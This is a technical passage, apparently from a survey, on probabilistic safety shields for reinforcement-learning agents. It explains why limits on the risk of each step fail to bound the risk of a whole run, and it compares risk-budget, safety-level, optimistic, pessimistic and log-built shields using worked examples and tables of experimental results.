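To find $H^*$, they suggest increasing the horizon until the system reaches the desired level of safety. They also offer a rule of thumb based on the automaton that tracks the safety rule, a diagram of everything the system has to store in order to detect a violation. The horizon should be the largest number of steps from the automaton's initial state to a violation. This is sensible for a rule with a deadline, such as one requiring a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. For "never crash", however, the automaton has only two states,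 and the rule of thumb gives a horizon of 1.

Some dangers build up too slowly for lookahead to detect within any practical horizon. The hovering drone from the discussion of value iteration has a total crash risk of 0.25, but its cumulative risk first reaches 0.01 after about 102,000 steps.

Another approach requires that the agent can get to safety before the horizon ends. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) applies it to systems without randomness. The shield allows an action only if a backup policy can then reach a set of states where it can stay safe forever, and can do so within a fixed number of steps. In three steps, the robot gets only as far as P3 on the shortcut, so this shield would block the shortcut. With this shield, a horizon that is too short causes unnecessary blocking instead of a crash. Storing risk values for the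 states at the end of the horizon extends the idea to systems with randomness.

### Late answers and crowded surroundings

The result can also come too late, especially with a long horizon, so Könighofer and colleagues require that the agent be able to wait. They also recommend that the average time between decisions be longer than the average computation time. They consider the method unlikely to work if the agent must decide at every step.

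Comparing averages isn't enough. At a horizon of 20, the Snake computations took less than a second on average but up to about three seconds. A robot with 1.5 seconds between junctions would satisfy the recommendation and still have to wait at some of them. Even if all 200 independent computations in a timing test finish in time, up to 1.5% of future ones could be late, at 95% confidence.

Waiting has to be safe as well. A robot that stops at a junction may be in the path of a forklift, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop at all. The designer should include waiting as an action in the safety model, so that the program computes the risk of waiting before the robot sets off towards the junction. If the robot waits, the other agents keep moving, and the program has to repeat the computation from their new positions.

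The program can sometimes decide whether to allow an action before the calculation finishes. Action risk never falls as the horizon grows, so if an action's risk exceeds an absolute threshold at $h = 10$, it also exceeds it at $h = 20$, and the program can block the action right away. An action that passes at $h = 10$ may still fail at $h = 20$. To allow an action early, the program can treat every state it hasn't yet processed as unsafe, which gives an upper bound on the risk. If that bound is below the threshold, the action can pass.

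The lookahead check is most likely to finish late when many other agents are nearby, which is often when the robot most needs the shield. Logged computation times rise with the number of agents in range. Average times measured on a quiet floor don't capture these delays, so timing tests should include the most crowded situations the robot may encounter.

The designer can shorten the horizon in a crowd, but the check may then miss a danger like the shortcut. Computing the risk from each agent separately is fast, but it fails when two pursuers trap the robot between them. Sampling handles large numbers of agents better but has a sampling error. If none of these is acceptable, the designer can find the largest number of nearby agents for which the check reliably finishes in time, and have the robot wait outside any area that contains more.

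## Why a limit on each step does not limit the whole run

Both designs allow an action if a sufficiently safe continuation exists, but neither makes the agent follow it. Each time the robot on Road chooses "fast", the calculation assumes that it will drive slowly from then on and gives a risk of 0.002, which is within a limit of 0.01. Repeated use adds up:

| Uses of "fast" | Probability of a crash by then |
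|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.181 |
| 347 | 0.501 |
| 1,000 | 0.865 |

A longer horizon doesn't help, because the action risk of "fast" is the same at every horizon.

Jansen and colleagues warn that a series of bad choices may violate the safety requirement with high probability, because their risk values hold only if all later choices are the best ones. Control engineers have the same problem with controllers that plan a few steps ahead. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) points out that limiting the risk at each time point of the plan does not guarantee the same limit for the path the system actually takes.

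### Three ways to treat a repeatable risk

Könighofer and colleagues discuss the choice in their 2025 article, using a small example. An agent has to keep the probability of reaching a bad state within four steps at or below 0.1. It can choose between a cautious action A and a riskier action B, and it meets the requirement as long as it takes B at most once. A shield could treat B in three ways:

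- allow B whenever the agent could still meet the requirement by choosing A from then on,
- allow B only if the agent hasn't already used it,
- never allow B.

They choose the first rule but admit that it lets the agent take B at every step and so break the requirement. They consider rules of the second kind conservative and hard to compute, and object that these rules restrict the agent because of past risks that did no harm. The third rule works in this example, but in other models it can block every action even though safe policies exist.

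Suppose the robot on Road has a 1,000-step mission, and its probability of crashing during the mission must be at most 0.01. The first rule allows "fast" 1,000 times. A rule that includes past risks in the total could allow it five times, for a total risk of just under 0.01. The third rule blocks even the first use.

The objection about past risks is partly right, because the next fast step is as risky for a robot that has survived 500 fast steps as for one that has just started. But an operator who promises a crash probability of at most 0.01 does so before the mission, so the promise has to cover the risk from all 1,000 steps.

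### Adding up the risk of a run

The total risk of a run can be calculated from the excess risks of the agent's actions. Suppose first that the shield stores the state risk $V$ without a step limit. Let $s_t$ and $a_t$ be the state and action at step $t$, and let a crashed robot stay crashed, with no further excess risk. For any agent,

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe by step } T) \leq V(s_0) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\bigr)\right],$$

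where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible runs.

The action risk $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is by definition the average of $V(s_{t+1})$, so at each step the state risk rises on average by exactly the excess risk of the chosen action. After $T$ steps, the average state risk is $V(s_0)$ plus the expected sum of the excess risks. Runs that have reached an unsafe state have $V = 1$, and all others have $V \geq 0$, so the proportion of unsafe runs can't exceed this average. The average is higher than the proportion only by the risk still ahead of the runs that have not yet failed.

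*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* uses the same argument to prove properties of its shields. Wang and Gros (2021) show a related result in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*. Under a fixed policy, the probability of finishing the mission safely stays the same on average as the mission goes on, if failed missions count as zero. An individual mission can still reach a state where that probability is much lower.

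For "fast", $V(s_0)$ is 0 and each use adds 0.002, provided that the robot has not crashed yet. The probability that it is still driving after $t$ fast steps is $0.998^t$, so the expected sum over 1,000 steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{999} 0.998^t \times 0.002 = 1 - 0.998^{1000} \approx 0.865.$$

The bound is exact here because a robot still on Road has a state risk of 0. On a single trip through the shortcut, the robot takes on an excess risk of 0.2 when it leaves Road. It has no choices inside the passage, so it adds none there, and the total is 0.2.

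The formula also works when some risk is unavoidable. In an example from *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, an agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% risk of immediate harm. In the third, it faces a 10% risk whatever it does. The starting risk is therefore 0.1. The first risky action has an action risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, an excess of 0.09. The second has the same excess, but the agent reaches it with probability 0.9, so it adds 0.081. Taking both brings the total risk to 0.271. If the limit for the run is 0.2, the agent can take either risky action but not both, and a shield can't tell from the current state whether the agent has already taken the first.

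### Danger beyond the horizon

A lookahead check with horizon $h$ adds another term. The action risk $Q_h(s_t,a_t)$ is the average of $V_{h-1}(s_{t+1})$, because the action itself uses up one of the $h$ steps. Once the robot arrives in $s_{t+1}$, the next check looks $h$ steps ahead again and finds $V_h(s_{t+1})$. The difference is danger that was too far away to affect the previous decision. Adding it at every step gives

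$$\Pr(\text{unsafe by step } T) \leq V_h(s_0) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(Q_h(s_t,a_t)-V_h(s_t)\bigr)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(V_h(s_t)-V_{h-1}(s_t)\bigr)\right].$$

The rest of the proof is unchanged. On Road, the starting risk is 0 and the other two terms are as follows:

| Action, taken once | Excess risk | Danger that appears later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast, any horizon | 0.002 | 0 | 0.002 |
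| shortcut, h = 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| shortcut, h = 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| shortcut, no step limit | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

At $h = 3$, the entire 0.2 appears only when the robot enters P1. A stricter threshold can't prevent this, because it limits only $Q_h$, which is still 0 when the robot makes its choice. Könighofer and colleagues list this limitation of their lookahead check, noting that the agent may reach a state where every available action is very risky.

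The "crossroads" experiment by Brorholt and colleagues shows how large this term can be. With a horizon of 75 steps, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, although the limit was 0.05. The agent made only one real choice, and a safe road was available, so the starting risk was 0 and the excess risk of the choice was at most 0.05. Unless the learned model was badly wrong, at least 0.35 of the risk must have appeared after the choice.

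This term can't explain why 8.3% of episodes in the aircraft simulation were unsafe, because the episodes end after 20 steps and the horizon of 100 covers them all. One possible cause is the fallback. It allows any action whose risk is within 0.01 of the safest action's, so the agent can add up to 0.01 of risk at every step where no action meets the limit.

### What each design can guarantee

A precomputed shield that stores risks without a step limit removes the last term. With an absolute threshold ε, each allowed action has an excess risk of at most ε. If the fallback is the safest action, it adds nothing, so the probability of an unsafe state within $T$ steps is at most

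$$V(s_0) + T\varepsilon.$$

This guarantee holds but is usually weak. With $V(s_0) = 0$, $T = 1{,}000$ and ε = 0.01, it gives an upper bound of 10, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. To guarantee a run-level limit of 0.01, the designer would have to set ε to 0.00001. The shield would then block "fast" completely, although five uses would be acceptable.

Wang and Gros do a similar calculation for limits on the probability, calculated at the start of the run, that the system is unsafe at a given step. For a mission of $N$ steps with a required safety probability $S$, their bound requires a safety probability of at least $1 - (1-S)/N$ at every step. For $N = 1{,}000$ and $S = 0.99$, that is 0.99999. They conclude that in long missions such limits become almost absolute prohibitions.

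If every action has some risk, however small, $V(s_0)$ can be 1 and the guarantee is empty. For a mission of known length $T$, the designer can instead store one table for each number of remaining steps. The shield then uses $V_{T-t}$ at step $t$, and the formula becomes exact:

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe by step } T) = V_T(s_0) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(Q_{T-t}(s_t,a_t)-V_{T-t}(s_t)\bigr)\right].$$

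It is exact because no steps remain at the end, so every run that is still safe has a risk of 0.

A lookahead check with a fixed horizon $h$ has no comparable guarantee, even with ε = 0. At $h = 3$, such a check allows the shortcut every time the robot is on Road, and the robot crashes within ten trips with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 0.89. Storing the values in a table helps only if they extend to the end of the run. Both designs need an additional rule, such as a risk budget for the run, to prevent the agent from accumulating excess risk through repeated choices. All of these bounds assume that the safety model is correct.

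### Faults of the relative threshold

In terms of excess risk, a relative threshold allows an action if

$$Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s) \leq \left(\frac{1}{\delta}-1\right)V_h(s).$$

The permitted excess is therefore proportional to the danger of the state. The shield allows the most added risk where the agent is already in the most danger, which is the wrong way round if the aim is to limit the total. With δ = 0.5, the agent may add as much risk as the state already has. The state risk can then double with every step, so an agent that starts at 0.001 could reach 1 after ten allowed actions.

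When the safest action has a risk of 0, the permitted excess is also 0. This is why the rule blocks "fast" on Road but allows the shortcut at $h = 3$.

Making "slow" more dangerous can cause the shield to allow "fast". Suppose "slow" crashes the robot with probability 0.0003 per step. At $h = 10$, the state risk of Road is then about 0.0030 and the action risk of "fast" is about 0.0047. The second risk is less than twice the first, so the shield allows "fast" with δ = 0.5. At $h = 1$, the two risks are 0.0003 and 0.002, and the shield blocks "fast" with the same δ. A value of δ tuned for one horizon may therefore allow different actions at another.

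*Towards Responsible AI* states the relative threshold in terms of the probability of avoiding harm, which removes some of these problems. With a parameter λ between 0 and 1, the rule allows an action if

$$1 - Q_h(s,a) \geq \lambda\,\bigl(1 - V_h(s)\bigr).$$

With λ = 0.99, the rule allows risks of up to 0.01 where the safest action has a risk of 0, so "fast" passes. Where the state risk is 0.3, it allows up to 0.307. It also always allows the safest action. But λ must be close to 1. In the thesis's example, λ is 0.5, the safest policy has a 10% risk, and an action that avoids harm with a probability of 20% counts as safe enough. The formula actually requires 45%, half of the safest policy's 90%, but that still allows a risk of 55%. Like the other thresholds, this rule doesn't limit how often a risky action is used, and at $h = 3$ it allows the shortcut.

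### The case for limiting each step

Per-step limits are popular mainly because they are simple. The shield needs only the current state, not a record of what the agent has done. Brorholt and colleagues say that they ignore past risk to keep the computation tractable. With a relative threshold, the designer can also compute each state's allowed actions separately, as in the Pac-Man study. Jansen and colleagues prove that a relative threshold always leaves the agent at least one allowed action, and an absolute threshold with a suitable fallback does the same.

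Per-step limits also reduce violations in practice. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver a package between buildings, in wind that blew it off course 5% of the time. They used a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer safety violations during training. The drone learned faster and earned higher rewards with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 than with no shield or with a threshold of 0, which sent it on a long detour around a building. In the "gravity" environment of Brorholt and colleagues, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in 4.5% with a shield that used the true probabilities.

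How much a per-step limit helps depends heavily on the model and the agent. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* compares a relative threshold with an additive rule, which limits the excess risk of each step. Its experiments cover all 36 combinations of four models, three agents and three run-level limits. The shields use risks calculated over an unlimited number of steps, so they account for dangers however far ahead they are. The table gives five of the combinations. The figures in brackets are the share of the agent's choices that each shield allowed.

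| Model and agent | Run-level limit | Risk, no shield | Risk, additive rule | Risk, relative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) |
| Power management, greedy | 0.01 | 0.479 | 0.479 (about 100%) | 0 (77%) |
| Small drone model, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.240 (about 100%) | 0 (21%) |
| Small drone model, random | 0.01 | 0.962 | 0.052 (84%) | 0 (72%) |
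| Large drone model, random | 0.05 | about 1 | 0.101 (76%) | 0 (76%) |

Under the additive rule, the risk over the whole run exceeded its limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. In power management, the rule allowed every choice the greedy agent made, but together those choices led to a risk of 0.479. In the small drone model, the rule cut the random agent's risk from 0.962 to 0.052, which was still five times the limit.

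The relative threshold kept the risk at 0 throughout, but only because every model had a starting risk of 0. It therefore blocked every action with any risk, whatever the value of δ, just as a shield for absolute safety would. In the corridor, it rejected 98% of the greedy agent's choices, even when the run-level limit was 0.2 and the agent's risk without a shield was only 0.125.

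## Shields that limit the risk of a whole run

The total risk of a run is at most the state risk at the start plus the expected excess risk of the agent's actions. A shield can therefore enforce a run-level bound by keeping a running total of the excess risk. Suppose the operator accepts a probability of at most $L$ that the system reaches an unsafe state during the run. No policy can reduce the risk below $V(s_0)$, the state risk at the start, so the agent's actions can add at most $L - V(s_0)$, which is the risk budget.

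### A running total of excess risk

The simplest design keeps one number per run, the sum of the excess risks so far. At step $t$, the shield allows an action only if the sum, including that action, still fits into the budget:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t}\bigl(Q(s_k,a_k)-V(s_k)\bigr) \leq L - V(s_0).$$

The safest action in a state has an excess risk of 0, so the shield always allows it and the agent always has an action available. The sum of excess risks stays within the budget in every run, so its average over all runs does too. The probability of reaching an unsafe state is therefore at most $L$ for any agent.

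On Road, the starting risk is 0 and each fast move adds 0.002 to it, so a limit of 0.01 allows five fast moves. The robot can make them at any time, but afterwards it has to drive slowly until the run ends. The shortcut would add 0.2, so the shield never allows it.

A learning agent should receive the remaining budget as an input. Otherwise the shield will sometimes allow "fast" on Road and sometimes block it, for no reason the agent can observe, and the agent can't learn to save the budget for when speed matters.

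If every action carries some risk, the calculation needs a fixed mission length. Suppose "slow" crashes the robot with probability 0.0003 per step and the mission takes 1,000 steps. A robot that always moves slowly then has a 0.259 probability of crashing during the mission, so a limit of 0.27 leaves a risk budget of about 0.0108 for fast moves. The shield needs a table for each number of remaining steps. A fast move adds 0.0013 to the risk at the start of the mission and 0.0017 at the end, because some of the robots that crash early would have crashed later anyway. The budget allows eight fast moves at the start or six at the end.

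Goodall and Belardinelli divide the allowance among the steps in advance, giving each step its own threshold. The thresholds must add up to at most the run-level limit, so each of $T$ steps could have a threshold of $L/T$, for example. The shield doesn't have to track what the agent has done, but any allowance the agent doesn't use at a step is lost. As calculated earlier, equal thresholds would block "fast" throughout a 1,000-step mission with a limit of 0.01. Thresholds of 0.0025 for each of the first four steps and 0 for the rest would let the robot drive fast, but only during those four steps.

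### Letting the agent divide the budget

A running total leaves the agent with the same budget in every possible outcome, even if the budget is useful in only some of them. Suppose a robot enters a building and ends up in the left or the right room with probability 0.5 each. In both rooms it can wait, which is harmless, or rush, which crashes it with probability 0.02. The limit for the run is 0.01. A running total blocks rushing in both rooms, because 0.02 exceeds the budget of 0.01. But a robot that rushes only in the left room has a total risk of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, which is within the limit.

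Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent decide how to divide its budget. Each state carries a safety level $q$, the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state that the agent may still have from there. The level at the start is $L$. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also names a level $q(s')$ for every state that could come next. The shield accepts the proposal if

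$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,q(s') \leq q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s') \geq U(s') \text{ for every } s'.$$

Here $U$ is an upper bound on the state risk $V$. The first condition prevents the agent from allocating more risk than it has, and the second prevents it from choosing a level that no policy could meet. An unsafe state has $U = 1$, so its level must be 1.

In the building, the agent can name a level of 0.02 for the left room and 0 for the right. The average is 0.01, so the shield accepts these levels, and the robot is allowed to rush if it ends up in the left room.

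$U$ must also satisfy the inequality from optimistic value iteration, which guarantees that some action keeps the average $U$ at the next state no higher than $U$ at the current state. The agent can always take that action and choose $U$ as the next levels, so it always has an allowed choice.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that chooses its actions and levels by these rules reaches an unsafe state with probability at most $L$. They show by induction that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps never exceeds the current level. For $n = 0$, this holds because unsafe states have level 1. The probability for $n+1$ steps is the average of the $n$-step probabilities over the possible next states. Each $n$-step probability is at most the level of its next state, and the average of these levels is at most $q$.

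The running total is a special case. Suppose the agent has a surplus of $x = q - V(s)$ and takes an action with excess risk $e$. If it names the level $V(s') + x - e$ for every next state, all of them get the same surplus, and the average level is

$$Q(s,a) + x - e = V(s) + x = q.$$

The first condition therefore holds, and the second holds as long as $e$ is at most $x$. For an unsafe next state, this rule gives a level of $1 + x - e$, although 1 is enough. An agent that assigns 1 instead can use the difference to raise the levels of the states in which it survives. After each fast move on Road, the level then falls from $q$ to $(q - 0.002)/0.998$, which is slightly more than $q - 0.002$. This hardly matters with a limit of 0.01, which still allows five fast moves. With a limit of 0.2, the robot can make 111 fast moves instead of 100.

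The shield also lets an agent earn the highest reward possible within the risk limit if $U$ equals the exact state risk, because the agent can set each next level to the actual risk of the policy it plans to follow. If $U$ is only close to the state risk, the best reward behind the shield is close to that optimum, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

Letting the agent name levels makes learning harder, because it has to learn which levels to name and each state now includes a continuous number. A hand-written planner that outputs only actions can't name levels, but the shield can apply the running-total rule for it.

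### Experiments with safety levels

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, in the following environments.

| Environment | States in the safety model | Limit | Steps per episode | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, small | 81 | 0.05 | 100 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, large | 900 | 0.05 | 250 | 100,000 |
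| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 |
| Pac-Man with one ghost | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

In media streaming, the agent keeps a data buffer from running empty, and using the fast setting in more than half the steps counts as unsafe. In the colour-bomb grids, it must reach a coloured zone without hitting a bomb, and in bridge crossing it must get past lava.

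The shielded agent stayed safe throughout training in all of them. In the grids, it also earned the maximum reward or nearly the maximum. It usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO. In bridge crossing it learned much more slowly, because the direct path was too risky and it had to find another.

These runs are too short to confirm the smallest limits. Media streaming had 625 training episodes per run, so an agent exactly at the limit of 0.001 would average fewer than one unsafe episode per run. The evidence for the bound is the proof, and the experiments mainly show that an agent can learn to use the levels.

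The shielded agent also did better than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two methods that try to learn a policy within a cost limit. Both seemed to learn the limit, but neither earned a high reward in every environment. The comparison is uneven, since only the shield had the exact safety model. Even with a limit of 0.5, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian failed to converge within a million steps in bridge crossing and the large colour-bomb grid, so strict limits weren't their only difficulty.

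### A budget based on learned risk

Without a model, the shield must estimate the risks from experience. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) trains a neural network, the cost critic, to estimate the lowest future cost the agent can achieve after each action. If the expected cost of the agent's proposal exceeds the agent's budget, the shield randomly replaces the proposal with the action that looks safest, just often enough to bring the expected cost back within the budget. It then gives every possible next state the same surplus, as a running total does.

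The guarantee depends on the critic's largest error Δ over all states and actions. With an initial budget $x_0$ and a discount factor γ, the expected discounted cost is at most

$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The experiments used γ = 0.995, which makes the second term 400Δ. An error of 0.01 could add 4 to the expected cost, and the cost limits were only 5 and 10. The agent's random exploratory actions add a further term. Δ is also hard to determine in a continuous environment without a model.

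Discounting weakens the guarantee further, because a cost incurred after $t$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.995$, a crash that costs 1 counts as 0.0067 if it happens at step 1,000. An agent certain to crash at that step would meet a limit of 0.01 on discounted cost, so the bound doesn't limit the probability of a crash over a long run.

In six simulated robot tasks, the method kept costs low but not always within the limit. Costs stayed below the limit throughout training in the two running and hopping tasks, and after a short initial phase in the two circle-driving tasks. In the two tasks with a goal among hazards, the method had some violations, but fewer than four of the five comparison methods had. The fifth was safe but earned almost no reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the method can reach the best possible reward only for environments without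 randomness, where each action has a single next state and the division of the budget doesn't matter. For random environments, they suggest learning which next states should get more of the budget.

### Why no shield can allow every safe policy

An ideal shield would keep every agent within the risk limit and never interfere with an agent that is already within it. For a limit of 0, the classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues does both. But Heck, Macák and colleagues prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with five states and no loops for which no shield does both.

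Their proof uses a model like the building with two rooms. In it, one policy rushes only in the left room, another only in the right room, and a third in both. The first two each have a total risk of 0.01, which is within the limit, but the third has a total risk of 0.02, which exceeds it.

Now suppose the robot is in the left room and proposes to rush. The shield knows what has happened so far and what the robot proposes, but not what the robot would have done in the right room. There are two possibilities:

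- If the shield blocks the move, it interferes with the policy that rushes only on the left, which is safe.
- If it allows the move, it has to block rushing in the right room, or the third policy would exceed the limit. It then interferes with the policy that rushes only on the right, which is also safe.

The original proof uses a model with a risk limit of 0.5 and a risky action that always ends in harm. To cover other limits, Heck and colleagues add a random step before this model, chosen so that the whole run is within its limit exactly when the risk on entering the original model is at most 0.5.

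*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield that uses safety levels admits every safe policy and no unsafe ones. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the two results define a shield differently. In the theorem, the shield receives only the history and the proposed action. With safety levels, it also receives the agent's plan for dividing the budget among the rooms it might enter next, which the agent must choose before it knows which room that will be.

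### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

For agents that propose only actions, Heck and colleagues define three kinds of shield that each give up part of the ideal.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible in every situation that didn't come up. It also adds up excess risks, but it multiplies each one by the probability $\Pr(h_k)$ that the run would develop as it did up to step $k$:

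$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(Q(s_k,a_k)-V(s_k)\bigr) \leq L - V(s_0).$$

This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices it allows in any single run are consistent with some safe policy. In the left room, rushing adds 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 to the total risk, so the shield allows it. It allows rushing in the right room for the same reason. A policy that rushes in both rooms has a total risk of 0.02.

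With more randomness, the weights can make the limit ineffective. Suppose Road also has a traffic light that turns red or green at random at each step and has no effect on crashes. The light halves the probability of the observed history at each step. Even if the robot always drives fast, the weighted sum never reaches 0.004, so a limit of 0.01 never stops it. The running total is unweighted, so it still stops the robot after five fast moves.

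The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about situations the agent didn't encounter. It starts from the highest risk any policy could have and tracks how much the agent's choices have reduced it, using the same weights. It allows riskier actions only once the reduction is large enough to bring the total risk within the limit. Every policy behind this shield is safe, and the shield interferes only if some unsafe policy would have made the same choices so far.

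That condition is easy to meet, so the pessimistic shield blocks many actions. It blocks rushing in both rooms, because the robot might have rushed in the other one. On Road it never allows "fast", because even after driving slowly for a long time, the robot could still drive fast forever.

A saturated shield is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any more policies. One saturated shield for the building allows rushing only in the left room, and another allows it only in the right room. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one.

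The table compares the designs for a robot that would rush in either room.

| Shield | Left room | Right room | Total risk (limit 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | blocks | blocks | 0 |
| Optimistic | allows | allows | 0.02 |
| Pessimistic | blocks | blocks | 0 |
| Saturated, one of several | allows | blocks | 0.01 |
| Safety levels, budget assigned to the left | allows | blocks | 0.01 |

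### Building a shield from logs

A designer can approach a saturated shield step by step, using a log of the agent's proposed choices. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then go through the log, where each entry contains a history and the choice the agent proposed after it. For each entry, the program computes how high the total risk could become if the shield allowed this choice in addition to everything it already allows. The program adds the choice to the shield only if this risk is within the limit.

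To compute this worst case, the program works backwards through the recorded histories. At each one, it assumes the most dangerous choice the shield allows. Where the records end, it uses the state risk $V$, because the shield allows only the safest actions from there on.

In the building example, suppose the first log entry is rushing in the left room. Allowing it makes the worst-case risk 0.01, so the program adds it to the shield. If the second entry is rushing in the right room, adding it would raise the worst-case risk to 0.02, so the program skips it. If the order were reversed, the shield would allow rushing only in the right room. An unimportant choice early in the log can use up the allowed risk and block a valuable choice later, so Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the log first.

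The program can also extend the shield while the agent is operating, but only at the end of each episode. In the first episode, the shield allows only the safest actions. After each episode, the program adds the agent's proposed actions that fit within the limit. The shield therefore blocks each new risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on. Heck and colleagues call this online shielding, although it is not a lookahead check.

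Extending the shield at every step would spare the agent the wait until the end of the episode, but it would break the guarantee. Suppose the robot enters the left room and proposes to rush. Nothing else is in the shield yet, so the worst-case risk is 0.01, and the program adds the choice and allows it at once. It would do the same if the robot entered the right room instead. The robot can therefore rush in whichever room it enters, with a total risk of 0.02. Each shield is safe by itself, but chance decides which one the robot gets. Waiting until the end of the episode avoids this because the shield is already fixed before the robot enters a room.

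The limit applies to each episode separately. With a limit of 0.01 per episode, the probability of at least one unsafe episode in 100 could be as high as 0.63.

The number of possible histories grows quickly with the length of a run, so few of the histories in a log may occur again. Heck and colleagues therefore also built memoryless shields, which make the same decision whenever the agent is in the same state. These shields generalize from less data and can take less storage, but they can't allow a risky action just once.

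### How the constructed shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on the models and agents from the earlier comparison of per-step rules. The corridor is a 5 by 3 grid with slippery ground and a pit. In power management, the agent must serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out. The two drone models have grids of 13 by 8 and 21 by 15 cells, with obstacles and a zone where other drones may collide with the agent's. The greedy agent ignores safety, the timid agent was trained with rewards that favour safe choices, and the random agent picks every available action equally often. The risk limits were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for the corridor, and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 for the other models. Each shield built from a log used a million steps of the agent's behaviour.

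The following table gives seven of the 36 combinations. Each cell shows the risk and, in brackets, the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The additive rule is the per-step limit on excess risk.

| Model and agent | Limit | No shield | Additive rule | Extended between episodes | Built from a log | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0.100 (20%) | 0.100 (20%) | 0 (2%) |
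| Power management, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0.479 (about 100%) | 0.047 (84%) | 0.050 (85%) | 0.044 (84%) |
| Power management, random | 0.2 | 0.131 | 0.131 (about 100%) | 0.005 (83%) | 0.006 (84%) | 0.131 (about 100%) |
| Small drone, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.240 (about 100%) | 0.160 (54%) | 0.200 (66%) | 0.054 (24%) |
| Small drone, timid | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.002 (73%) | 0.009 (81%) | 0.010 (83%) | 0 (55%) |
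| Small drone, random | 0.2 | 0.962 | 0.052 (84%) | 0 (72%) | 0 (72%) | 0.027 (81%) |
| Large drone, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0.139 (92%) | 0.197 (73%) | 0.200 (74%) | 0 (16%) |

The constructed shields keep the risk within the limit, and the risk often equals the limit. For the greedy agent in the small drone model, the additive rule left the risk at 0.240, while the shield built from a log reduced it to the limit of 0.200. To do this, the shield blocked a third of the agent's choices, although the agent had exceeded the limit by only 0.04.

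In power management, the shield built from a log blocked 16% of the random agent's choices, even though the agent was within the limit without a shield. The memoryless shield allowed almost everything. With the random agent in the small drone model, the shield built from a log was no more permissive than one that allows only the safest actions, probably because a random agent rarely repeats a history. In the large drone model, the additive rule happened to give the greedy agent more freedom and a lower risk, but it exceeded other limits with the random agent.

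In practice, the pessimistic shield allowed about the same choices as a shield that permits only the safest actions. The optimistic shield exceeded the limit in about half of the combinations. In the corridor, for instance, it left the random agent's risk at about 0.73 for every limit.

The figures for the optimistic and pessimistic shields and for the shield extended between episodes come from simulations of 50-step episodes, whereas the others come from exact computation. The 50-step limit can make the simulated risks too low. In power management, the optimistic shield allowed practically every choice of the greedy agent, yet the paper's table gives a risk of about 0.16 instead of the 0.479 without a shield, probably because the simulations stopped before many of the failures. For the greedy agent in the small drone model, simulation and exact computation agree closely, so the figure of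 0.160 above is more trustworthy.

Measurements for the greedy agent with a limit of 0.2 show that the constructed shields also need more computation and memory. The rates include simulation time.

| Shield | Decisions per second, small drone | Decisions per second, large drone | Memory, small drone | Memory, large drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive rule | 2,600 | 2,200 | 1.9 MB | 13.8 MB |
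| Optimistic | 1,800 | 1,500 | 4.1 MB | 10.1 MB |
| Extended between episodes | 700 | 900 | 431.6 MB | 98.8 MB |
| Built from a log | 1,600 | 1,800 | 228.6 MB | 126.4 MB |
| Memoryless | 1,200 | 1,600 | 193.9 MB | 116.5 MB |

Even 700 decisions per second is fast enough for most robots, but 432 megabytes may not fit on a small device. The memory depends mainly on how many different histories and choices the shield has stored. The shield extended between episodes needed over four times as much memory for the small drone model, which has 1,859 states, as for the large one, which has about 87,000. In the small model, lengthening episodes from 10 to 200 steps slows that shield from 2,200 decisions per second to 300.

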